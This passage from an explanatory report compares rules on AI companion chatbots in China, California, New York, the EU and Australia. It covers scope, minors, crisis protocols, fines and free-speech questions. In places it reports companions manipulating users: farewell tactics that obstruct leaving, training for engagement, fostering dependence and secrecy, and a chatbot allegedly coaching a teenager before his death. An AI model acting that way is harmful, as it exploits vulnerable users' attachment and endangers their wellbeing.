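Both bans appear to require a harmful result as well as bad behaviour. If so, they will be hard to enforce, because damage to a friendship is difficult to trace to an app. It couldn't be traced in the year-long survey of Character.AI users. A companion that makes a housebound man dependent might not break the first ban, since he has few relationships to damage.

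Article 10 prohibits companies from making it a goal of their service to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce addiction. But a company that trains its model on the time users spend with it, as MiniMax does, can say that its goal is satisfaction, and it isn't clear whether a regulator would disagree.

Article 19, the rule on leaving, is much easier to check. When a user asks to leave with a button, a voice command or a keyword, the service must stop promptly and not obstruct the user by continuing the interaction. Most of the farewell tactics that De Freitas and colleagues recorded would break this rule. The draft applied the duty only to "emotional companionship services", while the final version applies it to every covered service. It is unclear whether "I should get some sleep" counts as a request to leave.

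Article 18 requires a service to tell users that they are talking to AI, and to tell them again conspicuously if they show signs of dependence. The service must also remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use. This second requirement applies whether or not a user seems dependent, although Sixth Tone describes the two-hour reminder as being for users who do.

After two hours of continuous use, the final rules require services only to remind users to watch the time, whereas the draft would have required them to tell users to pause. The reminder can appear in the dialogue, so Theo could deliver it in character. Someone who talks for 110 minutes, has dinner and talks for another 110 might never get one. AI labels had little effect in experiments, so neither reminder seems likely to do much for a user who is already attached.

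### Children and teenagers

Nobody under 18 may have a virtual partner, virtual relative or other "virtual intimate relationship". Children under 14 need a guardian's consent for any other human-like service.

The draft did not ban virtual partners, but it required a guardian's consent before anyone under 18 could use AI for emotional companionship. Under the final rules, an AI girlfriend is illegal for a 15-year-old even if the parents approve, while a character presented as a friend needs no parental permission. A regulator might still decide that a very close friendship with a character is an intimate relationship, since the article gives partners and relatives only as examples.

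Services must offer a minor mode with reality reminders and time limits. Guardians must be able to receive safety alerts, see a summary of the child's use, block particular characters and restrict spending. Services must also take effective measures to identify minors, move them into this mode and let users appeal if the service gets their age wrong. The Measures don't specify how services should identify minors.

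### What changed after the draft

国家互联网信息办公室 (2025), the CAC's own notice, gives the full draft that the public could comment on until 25 January 2026. The main differences are these:

| Subject | Draft, December 2025 | Final Measures, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Emotional interaction | Continuing emotional interaction, with listed exclusions |
| User clearly at risk of suicide | A human takes over the conversation and the company contacts a guardian or emergency contact | The company intervenes and contacts a guardian or emergency contact |
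| Who must supply a contact | Minors and older users | Users in general |
| Older users | No imitation of their relatives | Guidance and risk warnings, with no ban on imitation |
| Training on conversations | Separate consent for all interaction data | Separate consent for sensitive personal information |
| Minors' chat histories | Guardians can have them deleted | No such right for guardians |
| Fines | None in the draft itself | 10,000 to 200,000 yuan |

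Removing the human takeover requirement makes the rules much easier to follow. At the error rates assumed in the earlier crisis-detector example, a service would have more than 11,000 alarms a week per million users, although only some would involve an explicit statement about suicide. Singer and Sheehan also cite the scholar Jeremy Daum's objection that a stranger suddenly joining a conversation the user thought was private could make things worse.

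But the final version relies more on the user's family. The company must call the contact when a user clearly shows signs of suicide or self-harm, and when the user has suffered or faces a serious financial loss. Like an alert to parents, the call could put some users in danger, such as an adult hiding debts from a violent partner. The Measures let the company decide what other help to provide, so a user in crisis may never speak to trained staff.

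The draft's ban on imitating an older person's relatives would have stopped an older widower from talking to a simulation of his late wife. The final rules allow this and only require the company to guide him towards healthy use, warn him of the risks and answer his requests for help.

The change to training data matters most to developers. Chinese services generally train on users' conversations unless users opt out. The draft would have required each user to opt in, but the CAC softened this, as Singer and Sheehan had predicted it might. Under the final rule, a company could probably train on Dana's remark that the interview went badly, but would need separate consent to train on sensitive information, such as a message about her depression. Sorting millions of messages this way will be difficult. The rule also seems to allow the kind of reward model Chai built, because whether a user keeps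 writing isn't obviously sensitive information.

The draft also called for training data to reflect "excellent traditional Chinese culture". The final version drops that phrase but still requires data to conform to socialist core values.

Geopolitechs had criticized guardians' power to delete chats, imagining a 16-year-old who loses years of conversations with a virtual companion because a parent sent one email. Removing that power is an improvement, although parents can still block the companion.

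### Assessments, app stores and fines

A provider must carry out a safety assessment and send the report to the provincial internet regulator when it has at least a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. That threshold is low for a popular app; Talkie and Xingye together had about 20 million monthly users in 2025. A provider must also carry out an assessment before it launches a human-like service or adds such a feature, so even a new app with no users needs one.

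The assessment covers things such as users' ages, how long they use the service, their complaints and how the service handles crises. The provincial regulator reviews the reports every year and can inspect a company on site. App stores must check that an app's assessment and filings are complete, and must reject, suspend or remove apps that break the rules.

The fines are small. A company that refuses to correct a violation, or commits a serious one, faces a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, or about $1,500 to $15,000. If the violation harms someone's life or health, the fine is 100,000 to 200,000 yuan. Even the maximum, about $30,000, is less than Talkie and Xingye earned in half a day in 2025. Italy's fine against Luka over Replika was almost 190 times as large.

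Companies have more to fear from other penalties than from the fines in the Measures. Regulators can stop an app from registering new users or order it to close, and app stores can remove it. Companies may also face larger fines under other Chinese laws, because the Measures' own fines apply only where those laws set none.

### Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao withdraw their characters

Tencent, ByteDance and Alibaba responded by removing custom characters from their assistants, three of the largest in China. Tencent ended the feature in Yuanbao on 30 June. ByteDance announced on 3 July that it would remove the feature from Doubao on 15 July, the day the Measures took effect, and Alibaba made a similar announcement for Qwen on 4 July. *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Alibaba planned to disable Qwen's human-like and user-made characters on 10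 July.

The shutdown was less orderly than the announcements suggested. 程 (2026) found in *告别“赛博恋人”？* that people could still open recommended characters in both apps on the afternoon of 15 July, though they could no longer create new ones in Doubao. Doubao's characters tab disappeared that evening.

The Measures didn't require the withdrawals, since adults may still have virtual partners. Doubao gave "product function adjustments" as its reason. According to Zhang Linghan, users had made more characters than the companies could check. A character built as a tool might have gradually become a companion, and closing the feature was safer than looking for every such case. In Science and Technology Daily's *AI拟人化互动服务不得踩红线* (2026), the computer scientist Sang Jitao links the withdrawals to long-term memory and role settings, which together can make a character feel like a real person.

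For some users the loss was severe. *“擦边”，一夜终结* (2026), from the magazine China News Weekly (中国新闻周刊), describes a woman who cried when she saw Doubao's notice. She had been talking to a character from a television drama for a year and a half, since a time when she was struggling with her family and her studies. Another user, whose boyfriend had died in a car accident in late June, cloned his voice in Doubao and added his personality and their shared memories. The notice arrived four days after the character was finished, and to the user it felt like losing him again.

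One user in the article had noticed a change months earlier, in April, when a "gentle older sister" character became colder and started refusing hugs, saying the user was too young. The user suspected the company was already preparing for the rules. Replika's users had a similar experience in 2023.

ByteDance handled the withdrawal better than Luka had. It gave users 12 days' notice and until 15 October to move their data to Maoxiang, its dedicated companion app. Qwen's users were to lose their characters' settings and past conversations. The Measures require only that a company announce a shutdown in advance, or promptly afterwards if it can't, so ByteDance's and Qwen's approaches were probably both lawful.

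According to Sixth Tone, other companion apps reported an influx of users from Doubao and Qwen, and began asking for identity documents or similar proof. Moving these users to separate companion apps makes it easier to apply special rules to companions, but it could also leave people worse protected. In the tests of English-language products, dedicated companions handled crises much worse than most assistants did. Nobody has shown that Maoxiang handles them worse than Doubao, but a regulator that pushes users from Doubao to Maoxiang should find out whether it does.

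By 15 July, one consumer website also had 344 complaints about AI characters, including some from paying customers. One person who claimed to be under 18 had paid to unlock a companion, and complained that the app then kept demanding changes to the character and had restricted much of the chat. Not all the complaints concern the new rules. Another customer was angry that an "AI girlfriend" membership with unlimited chat later required an upgrade.

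### Enforcement

Local regulators began acting before the Measures took effect, partly in response to journalists. In April and May 2026, reporters from 南都N视频 tested several companion apps and found that a user could skip the teenage mode with one tap. Labels identifying AI content were unclear, and many ready-made characters were sexualised. On 28 May, the internet regulator in a district of Hangzhou said it had made one of the apps, EchoMe, withdraw from app stores until it fixed the problems. EchoMe had not returned by 21 July.

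Other apps changed their age checks. Zhumengdao began requiring adults to verify their real names. MoMood stopped its service on 21 May. When the reporters tried it again in July, users who said they were under 18 had to enter a guardian's details and could then choose only English practice or characters offering information about emotional health.

A third app, Miaowu Xiaoshouji, had added real-name checks by the time the Measures took effect, but the reporters still found large numbers of sexually suggestive characters on it, including one described as 16 years old.

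On 20 July, the CAC announced a four-month national campaign to protect minors online. 南都N视频 reports that the campaign's targets include AI characters that produce suggestive or vulgar content. In the second stage, officials were to check how apps control entry to and exit from minor mode, and whether that mode still contains addictive features. Tian Feng, an AI analyst, says an earlier campaign in Shanghai removed 14,000 characters that broke the rules. That figure suggests regulators are willing to act on a large scale, but it does not show how many children had used those characters or whether similar ones replaced them.

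The safety assessments could provide better evidence. If companies measured time spent and users' ages in the same way before and after July, regulators could see whether late-night use fell and whether teenagers left or registered as adults. The Measures don't require anyone to publish these figures. Independent researchers would also need to follow the people who left, because a fall in use on Doubao could mean that its users had moved to Maoxiang.

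### Objections to the rules

董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, support special rules for companions but object that the final text defines its main concepts poorly and leaves it unclear who is responsible. One company may train a companion's model while another runs the app, so they want separate duties for direct and indirect providers. They also criticize the Measures for identifying vulnerable people by a single standard, and would consider a user's mental state as well. This makes sense because a healthy 70-year-old may need less protection than a severely depressed 30-year-old, but companies would then have to find out which users are depressed.

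That is already a problem with the Measures, because a service can notice dependence or despair only by analysing what people write. The draft told companies to assess users' emotions and how dependent they were. The final version drops that instruction but keeps duties that require such an assessment. It also requires companies to keep network logs, and older Chinese rules on AI-generated media require users to verify their identities. Together, these requirements can link a person's private conversations to their legal name, in a system that the Ministry of Public Security helps enforce.

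The Measures require companies to protect privacy and limit sharing with third parties, except where the law provides otherwise. Zhang Jiyu, a law professor quoted by Xinhua, defends a graduated approach in which software gives most users a supportive reply and alerts a contact only in serious cases. This seems reasonable if the software is accurate, though some people may hide suicidal thoughts if they expect a call to their family. The scholar Xin Yanyan broadly supports the Measures but says in *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (Legal Affairs Reference, 2026) that the balance between protecting users and respecting their autonomy still needs work.

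The political rules have little to do with companionship. Article 8 bans content that incites subversion, promotes "historical nihilism" (the Communist Party's term for versions of history that undermine its own) or violates socialist core values. Similar duties already applied to generative AI, so companion apps have lost little freedom. But a companion built to listen to anything may change the subject when a user wants to talk about a relative's arrest. The rules also give large platforms another reason to close user-made characters, because each one adds to the risk of producing banned content.

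Another criticism is that the Measures restrict what lonely people use without making them less lonely. Zhang (2026), in *China’s crackdown on AI companions won’t fill the emotional void*, argues that policymakers should also look for ways to support people who seek comfort from AI. Demand has not gone away. On 30 June, two weeks before the Measures took effect, the Chinese company UBTech launched lifelike humanoid robots for adults who want emotional companionship, priced from 119,800 to 990,000 yuan (roughly $18,000 to $150,000). The company says the robots are companions and "not boyfriends, girlfriends or partners".

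Zhang's criticism is fair as a comment on social policy but weaker as an argument against the Measures. A rule requiring apps to let users leave is worthwhile even if it doesn't help them make friends. The criticism applies more strongly to the removal of companions from Doubao and Qwen, because adults lost companions the law still allowed them to have. The woman who had been talking to the television character told China News Weekly that people she had confided in thought she was being melodramatic.

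## Laws on companion chatbots in the United States, Europe and Australia

The United States has no national law on AI companions, so a teenager's legal protection depends mostly on where they live. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that twelve states had passed some kind of law on consumer chatbots by July 2026. California and New York have gone furthest. Both first required disclosure and crisis referrals, and have since passed laws on how a chatbot may behave towards a child.

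### California's SB 243

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses in ordinary language and "is capable of meeting a user's social needs". The definition applies regardless of how the company markets the system.

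The law excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical help. It also excludes video game characters, but only if they can't discuss mental health, self-harm, sexual conduct or anything else unrelated to the game. A smart speaker's voice assistant is exempt if it doesn't sustain a relationship with the user or tend to provoke an emotional response.

Some duties apply whatever the user's age. A company must tell users that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person might take it for a human. It can't offer the chatbot without a crisis protocol, which must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a hotline or text line. It must publish the details of that protocol, and it must warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors.

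If the company knows that a user is a minor, it must always disclose that the chatbot is AI. At least every three hours in a continuing conversation, it must remind the minor of this and suggest a break. It must also take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct, but a written romance without such instructions is legal.

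The word "knows" is a serious weakness in SB 243. The law doesn't require anyone to find out a user's age, so a company can avoid some duties by never asking.

From 1 July 2027, companies must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they made and what protocols they use. The number of referrals will be hard to interpret, because a high count could mean that many users are in crisis or that the detector raises too many false alarms, and a service that misses most crises would report a low count. Companies must use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thoughts, but their figures won't be comparable unless they use similar methods.

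Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. A missing crisis protocol should be easier to prove than a defective design, but the person must still show that the violation caused the injury.

### SB 1119, or Adam's Law

Newsom signed SB 1119 on 10 September 2026. Its official short name, Adam's Law, refers to Adam Raine. Senator Steve Padilla's office says Raine died after "coaching by ChatGPT", which his parents allege and OpenAI denies.

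The full text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), sets these defaults for users under 18:

- one hour in a single continuous session
- two hours a day across all of a company's companion chatbots
- no push notifications
- no memory of earlier conversations, with some flexibility for 16- and 17-year-olds

Only a parent with a linked account can change the limits, so they stay in place if no parent has linked one. Turning off notifications would stop messages like Theo's "Kept thinking about you at the ovens" from appearing on a child's phone.

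When the user is a child, the company must also take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from expressing romantic interest, claiming to have emotions, encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support or flattering the child excessively. The same applies to asking for gifts or purchases to keep the relationship going, encouraging the child to hide their use, and discouraging breaks. The rule on breaks would cover many of the farewell tactics that De Freitas and colleagues found.

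Before releasing a new or substantially changed companion, the company must assess the risks to children, reduce them and document what it did. It must also publish a child safety policy. An independent auditor later checks whether the company followed its policies and the law. The attorney general receives a summary, and the public gets a shorter one.

If a company finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must alert a linked parent, give the child a quick way to connect to a crisis line such as 988, or do both. It could therefore comply without telling the parents. It must tell the child about any alert, and it shouldn't send one that would put the child at risk of serious harm. But if it knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, it must notify a parent where practicable and keep the relevant records for at least three years.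 Families in the existing lawsuits have depended heavily on such records.

Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. A negligent violation affecting 10,000 children could therefore cost up to $50 million, compared with a maximum of about $30,000 under China's Measures. Children who suffer actual harm, or their parents, can sue for damages over failures in crisis response, default limits or chatbot behaviour. Claims for emotional harm require serious distress, and there is no $1,000 minimum award, unlike under SB 243.

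The provisions start at different times:

| Date | What starts or ends |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | Companies must determine users' ages or plan to protect everyone as a child; SB 243's special duties for known minors end |
| 1 July 2027 | Risk assessments, default limits, crisis alerts, behaviour rules and limits on using children's data |
| 1 January 2028 | Deadline for the attorney general's complaints system and for companies to test their safety controls with children and parents |
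| 1 January 2029 | Deadline for the first audits of existing chatbots by companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue |

This timetable seems to leave a six-month gap in protections for minors. SB 1119 deletes the three-hour reminder and SB 243's other special duties for minors without giving a later date for the deletion, so they should end on 1 January 2027, before their replacements start. The crisis protocol for users of all ages continues. Losing the reminder may not matter much, because there is little evidence that reminders work, but the rule against producing sexual images for known minors also lapses. Other laws, including those on child sexual abuse material, still apply.

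### New York's two laws

New York acted before California. WSKG (2025) reports that state lawmakers put rules on AI companions in the budget they passed in May 2025. By November, Governor Kathy Hochul was writing to AI companies to remind them that the law was in force, according to WSHU's *Hochul reminds tech companies about new law on AI chatbots* (2025).

The 2025 law covers systems designed to simulate a sustained human relationship. They must detect signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to a crisis service. They must also state that they are not human at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours while it continues. The three-hour reminder applies to adults as well, unlike the one in SB 243. The state attorney general enforces the law and can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

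Governor Hochul signed New York's next law, S 9051, on 28 October 2026, according to Levy's Associated Press report, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026) appeared in June, when the bill had only passed the legislature. The final vote was on 5 June, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* (2026). The reports also differ on the law's effect, with the Tech Times title describing a ban on companion chatbots for children and Levy's describing a ban on "unsafe" chatbot behavior with them.

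The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) lists twelve "unsafe AI companion features" that companies can't provide to anyone under 18, though it doesn't ban companions for minors by name. The features include suggesting that the chatbot is human or has human emotions, claiming a personal relationship with the user, offering personal opinions, flattering the user and asking unprompted questions about emotions. The list also covers sexual content, encouraging secrecy, and promoting suicide, self-harm, eating disorders or drug abuse.

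It's fair to call the law a ban on dedicated companion apps in practice, because not much of a companion is left without these features. Theo couldn't be a 29-year-old baker, because the law covers fictional human characters, and he couldn't be Dana's friend.

The law also applies beyond those apps, to any generative AI system, including ChatGPT, that provides "ongoing, adaptive responses" in ordinary language. A history app that lets pupils interview a simulated Abraham Lincoln could break it too. The exemption for research and technical help applies only if the system can't respond on other topics.

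New York's rule on memory may cause the most trouble. It bars a chatbot from using information about a minor's health, well-being or personal life that it learned more than twelve hours ago or in an earlier session. This would stop a companion from building a profile of a child's fears, but a crisis detector may need those earlier messages to recognise an indirect sign of suicidal intent. California's definition of memory excludes information needed to keep a child safe. New York's rule has no such exception, though the attorney general could address this in regulations under the law.

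### A teenager under three sets of rules

Suppose that a 16-year-old talks to a romantic companion for three hours without a break and mentions thoughts of self-harm. Suppose also that the company knows her age and that her parents haven't changed any settings. The rules would then require the following:

| | California, SB 243 (during 2026) | California, SB 1119 (from July 2027) | New York, both laws (from January 2027) | China (since July 2026) |
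|---|---|---|---|---|
| The romance | Legal, but with limits on sexual content | The company must take reasonable measures to prevent it | Illegal | Illegal |
| Three hours of chat | A reminder at three hours to take a break | The session ends after one hour | A notice that it is AI, at the start and at three hours | Time limits in minor mode, and a reminder at two hours |
| The mention of self-harm | Referral to a crisis service | Referral, plus a parental alert or direct crisis-line access if the threat is credible and imminent | Referral to a crisis service | The company intervenes and contacts her guardian if the signs are clear |

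In California, she could not have the three-hour conversation on one app from July 2027, because her sessions there could total no more than two hours a day. She could still switch to another company's app when her time ran out. Under New York's law, she could talk all night to a chatbot without a persona.

The laws differ most in who learns about a child's self-harm. In China, the company must call the child's guardian if the child clearly shows signs of it. In New York, nobody has to tell the parents. In California, whether a parent is told depends on how imminent the threat is, whether a parent has linked an account, and which response the company chooses. China's rule gives a caring parent the best chance to help, but it could also inform a parent who is causing the child's distress.

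None of these rules clearly requires a trained person to join the conversation. A crisis line can connect a user with one, but only if the user contacts it.

If a company mistook a girl for an adult, California's SB 243 would still require the crisis referral but not the reminder for minors. New York's new law would bar the company from offering her a romantic chatbot until it had used an approved method to establish that she wasn't a minor. China allows virtual partners for adults, so her protection there would depend on how well the company identified minors.

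### Federal inquiries and rival bills

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, ordered seven companies to explain how they make money from users' engagement with companion chatbots, develop the chatbots' characters, test for harm and protect children. The companies were Alphabet, Character.AI's owner, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The makers of Replika, Chai and Talkie did not receive orders. The FTC used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law.

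In Congress, the GUARD Act comes closest to New York's approach. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 30 April 2026, according to *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), published by the senator's office. It would ban AI companions for minors and require all chatbots to disclose that they are neither human nor licensed professionals. Companies could face criminal penalties if their chatbots engaged in sexual conduct with minors or urged them to harm themselves or others.

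Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff introduced a separate bill, the SAFE KIDS Act, in June. It would rely on safeguards, setting federal rules on child safety, privacy and parental control (Ripon Advance, *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis*, 2026).

Both bills are separate from the broader children's online safety packages, on which the House and Senate disagree. On 29 June 2026, the House passed the KIDS Act by 267 votes to 117. PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package* (2026) reports that the act would require chatbots to disclose that they are AI. This would add little to existing state law on companions.

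The Senate's Kids Online Safety Act includes a "duty of care" that would require platforms to treat children's safety as a primary consideration in design. The House package leaves this duty out, which Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026) identifies as the main dispute. *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act* (Hagen, 2026) reports that a Senate committee unanimously sent its version to the full Senate on 5 August. The committee advanced four proposals that day, some covering AI chatbots. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that several senators had called the House package "toothless".

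The other disagreement is over whether federal law should override state law. PYMNTS describes the House package as a minimum standard that states could exceed. The package doesn't include the language blocking state AI laws that many Senate Republicans and technology companies want. Even so, 44 attorneys general warned that it could limit their ability to enforce stronger protections. A weak federal disclosure rule would do little harm alongside Adam's Law, but if it replaced Adam's Law, children in California would lose most of their new protections.

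For now, the state laws matter most. Levy reported in October that Congress had done little to regulate AI and that President Trump had warned states not to regulate it.

### The European Union

The EU has no law written specifically for AI companions. Several general laws apply, including the data-protection law that Italy used against Replika's developer.

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required chatbots to tell people that they are interacting with AI unless this is obvious. It doesn't require repeated reminders. The Act also bans AI that uses purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, or exploits vulnerabilities such as a person's age, to distort behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

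"Significant harm" is a high threshold. A teasing farewell that keeps someone in a chat a little longer would hardly meet it by itself. A companion could meet it by drawing a depressed 14-year-old away from everyone who might help, but a regulator would have to show that its techniques were manipulative and that significant harm was likely.

Suing may soon become easier in the EU. The revised product liability directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and covers medically recognised psychological harm. In Garcia's case against Character.AI, the judge had to decide whether an app counted as a product, a question the directive largely settles in the EU. Claimants must still show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, though courts can presume either in some technically complex cases.

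In November 2025 the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution calling for a minimum age of 16 for AI companions and social media. Children aged 13 to 15 would be allowed to use them with a parent's consent.

### Australia

Australia regulates AI companions mainly by restricting the content they can show children. In September 2025 the eSafety Commissioner, the country's online-safety regulator, registered industry codes that cover AI companion chatbots. Since 9 March 2026, services that could produce sexual material or content promoting self-harm, suicide or disordered eating have had to keep such content from children, using age assurance where the risk requires it. Breaches can carry penalties of up to A$49.5 million.

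In October 2025 the Commissioner also ordered Character.AI and the makers of Nomi, Chai and Chub AI to explain how they protect children. The orders covered some of the smaller apps that the FTC's inquiry had left out.

Australia's codes do little about attachment to chatbots. They regulate explicit stories more strictly than claims of friendship, so a chatbot could tell a lonely 13-year-old every evening that it is their best friend without producing any restricted content. New York's law would prohibit that.

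### Companions only, or every chatbot

People who want laws limited to companions argue that most children use chatbots for schoolwork and ordinary questions, and that only a small group of products has the riskiest features. They worry that under a broader law, developers may make a homework assistant cold or block children from it to avoid liability. Crowell & Moring's *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities* points to this risk even in SB 243, because a general assistant can also meet a user's social needs. The law's sponsors say they wrote it to protect children from the effects of continuing social interaction with companions.

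A narrow law, however, would miss most of the use that concerns people. Adam Raine used ChatGPT. In the UK survey by Kirk and colleagues, most people who had turned to AI for company or support used ChatGPT or a similar assistant. A company could also avoid a rule based on marketing by calling its companion an assistant.

This second argument seems stronger, but it supports covering all chatbots that behave in certain ways, not applying every rule to every chatbot. A crisis protocol makes sense wherever a child might mention suicide, but a ban on offering opinions makes much less sense for an assistant that a pupil asks to compare two essays. California's Adam's Law is closer to this approach than New York's is, since it mostly targets particular claims and pressures.

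### Bans or safeguards

The argument for a ban is that safeguards work only if the chatbot responds safely in conversations nobody is watching. Companion apps did badly in the tests with teenagers in crisis, and their protections can weaken as a conversation goes on. If children can't open the app, their safety doesn't depend on its crisis detector. Character.AI itself decided to end open-ended chat for minors after trying several milder measures.

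Opponents argue that a ban would also cut off children who use chatbots safely, including some who have no one else to talk to. Newsom relied partly on this argument when he vetoed AB 1064 in October 2025, saying it could unintentionally ban minors from using companion chatbots at all. The bill would have kept children from companion chatbots that could foreseeably cause certain harms. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026) describes AB 1064 as complementary to SB 243. Ambrose also prefers targeted safeguards and parental controls, and warns against denying children beneficial tools.

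Either policy would affect many teenagers. *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human* (Yanes, 2026) cites a Common Sense Media survey in which 52% of 13- to 17-year-olds used AI companions at least a few times a month. It also cites a RAND study in which 19.2% of 12- to 21-year-olds had used chatbots for advice or help when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed. The two figures measure different things, and the second is probably closer to the group with the most to lose from a rule that is too strict or too lax.

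There is no good evidence yet on whether a ban makes teenagers safer. The case for banning romantic companions for children is still fairly strong, because the possible harm is serious and nobody has shown a benefit that depends on the romance. The case is weaker for friendly characters, and weaker still for a general assistant that responds kindly when a user mentions a bad day. New York's law treats all three in much the same way.

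### Free speech

Industry groups object both to laws that restrict what chatbots say and to laws that require particular messages. In a case about social media rather than companion chatbots, NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, makes the second objection. It argues that New York can't force websites to display warnings the state has written (Foster, 2026, *NetChoice Sues New York*).

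The argument is weaker against a law requiring a notice that a chatbot is AI. US courts generally allow governments to require factual, uncontroversial disclosures about a product, and it is hard to dispute that Theo is software. A required warning that companions harm mental health would be easier to challenge, because the evidence is mixed.

Restrictions on a chatbot's replies may be harder to defend under the First Amendment. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to children, ruling that the state could not restrict such speech simply because children were the audience. Companies could argue that a chatbot playing a fictional boyfriend deserves the same protection. New York's ban on "personal opinions" looks especially vulnerable because it isn't limited to harmful opinions or emotional topics.

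States can reply that a companion, unlike a finished game or book, responds to one child's disclosures and can use them to keep the child talking, and may be selling the child more messages at the same time. The judge in Garcia's case was not prepared to treat a model's output as speech at that early stage. States also have more room to regulate sexual material, and in 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites.

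Rules on session length, notifications and parental controls are probably easier to defend in court than a ban on flattery, because they don't depend on the ideas in a chatbot's reply. Courts could still reject them, since a time limit also restricts how much a teenager can read. If courts strike down the broadest parts of New York's law, the rest may survive, because the law allows its provisions to stand separately.

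### The privacy cost of checking ages

A law can't treat children differently without some way to identify them. Under SB 243, for example, a company can avoid the duties for minors by not learning which users are minors. Supporters of age checks can also point to Replika, which in 2023 had no effective way to keep children away from sexual conversations.

But identifying children usually means checking adults too. Character.AI reports that minors hold about 10% of its US accounts. A service with the same share would have to check about ten people to find each child, and the other nine would give up some privacy without needing the protection. PYMNTS reports that privacy advocates have raised similar objections to the House package.

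California has the phone's operating system or app store send the user's age bracket to the chatbot company, so that the company doesn't need to see an identity document. The age bracket will still be wrong when a child uses a parent's phone or when someone entered the wrong age during set-up. Companies can also skip the age check by giving all users the protections for children.

New York requires more than one method of checking age, and at least one must either avoid government identification or keep the user anonymous to the company. Companies can take a user's word that they are a minor, but not that they are an adult. They must delete the age-check data immediately unless another legal duty requires them to keep it. These limits are sensible, though users cannot easily confirm that a company has deleted anything.

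### Lobbying and exemptions

Companies have often had more success narrowing these bills than stopping them. An early version of SB 243 would have required outside audits and restricted reward techniques that encourage excessive use. By the time Newsom signed it, both provisions had been removed, and child-safety groups, including Common Sense Media, had withdrawn their support over late changes. Technology trade groups also campaigned against AB 1064 before Newsom vetoed it.

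Some exemptions are easy to justify, such as one for a shop's chatbot that can discuss only deliveries. Children are unlikely to confide in it, and an annual risk assessment would waste money. Companies can also fairly complain about conflicting state rules. Ambrose counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety and warns of a patchwork of laws that makes compliance harder without protecting children. A large company could often follow the strictest rule everywhere, but a small one might have to leave some states.

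Companies can also reasonably complain about vague wording. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told LaCasse that New York's law leaves it unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins. California bans praise that is excessive for the context, whereas New York bans flattery without defining it. Because penalties can reach $25,000 per violation, a cautious developer might stop a chatbot from telling a 12-year-old that an essay is good.

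Critics of exemptions worry that the products most in need of scrutiny will escape it. Under Adam's Law, for example, companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue don't need an audit until 2032. This spares small developers a large expense, but it will probably also exempt nearly every dedicated companion company, since all the companion apps in Appfigures' count together earned far less than $500 million from users in 2025. The audit requirement will apply mainly to large companies such as OpenAI and Google, whose assistants generally handled simulated crises better than the companion apps did.

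Revenue is a poor measure of risk. Smaller companies exempt from audits still have to follow the law's other rules, but until someone complains or sues, the state will mostly have to rely on their own claims of compliance. California could instead require audits when a companion has a certain number of child users, and let small companies share the cost of a standard test.
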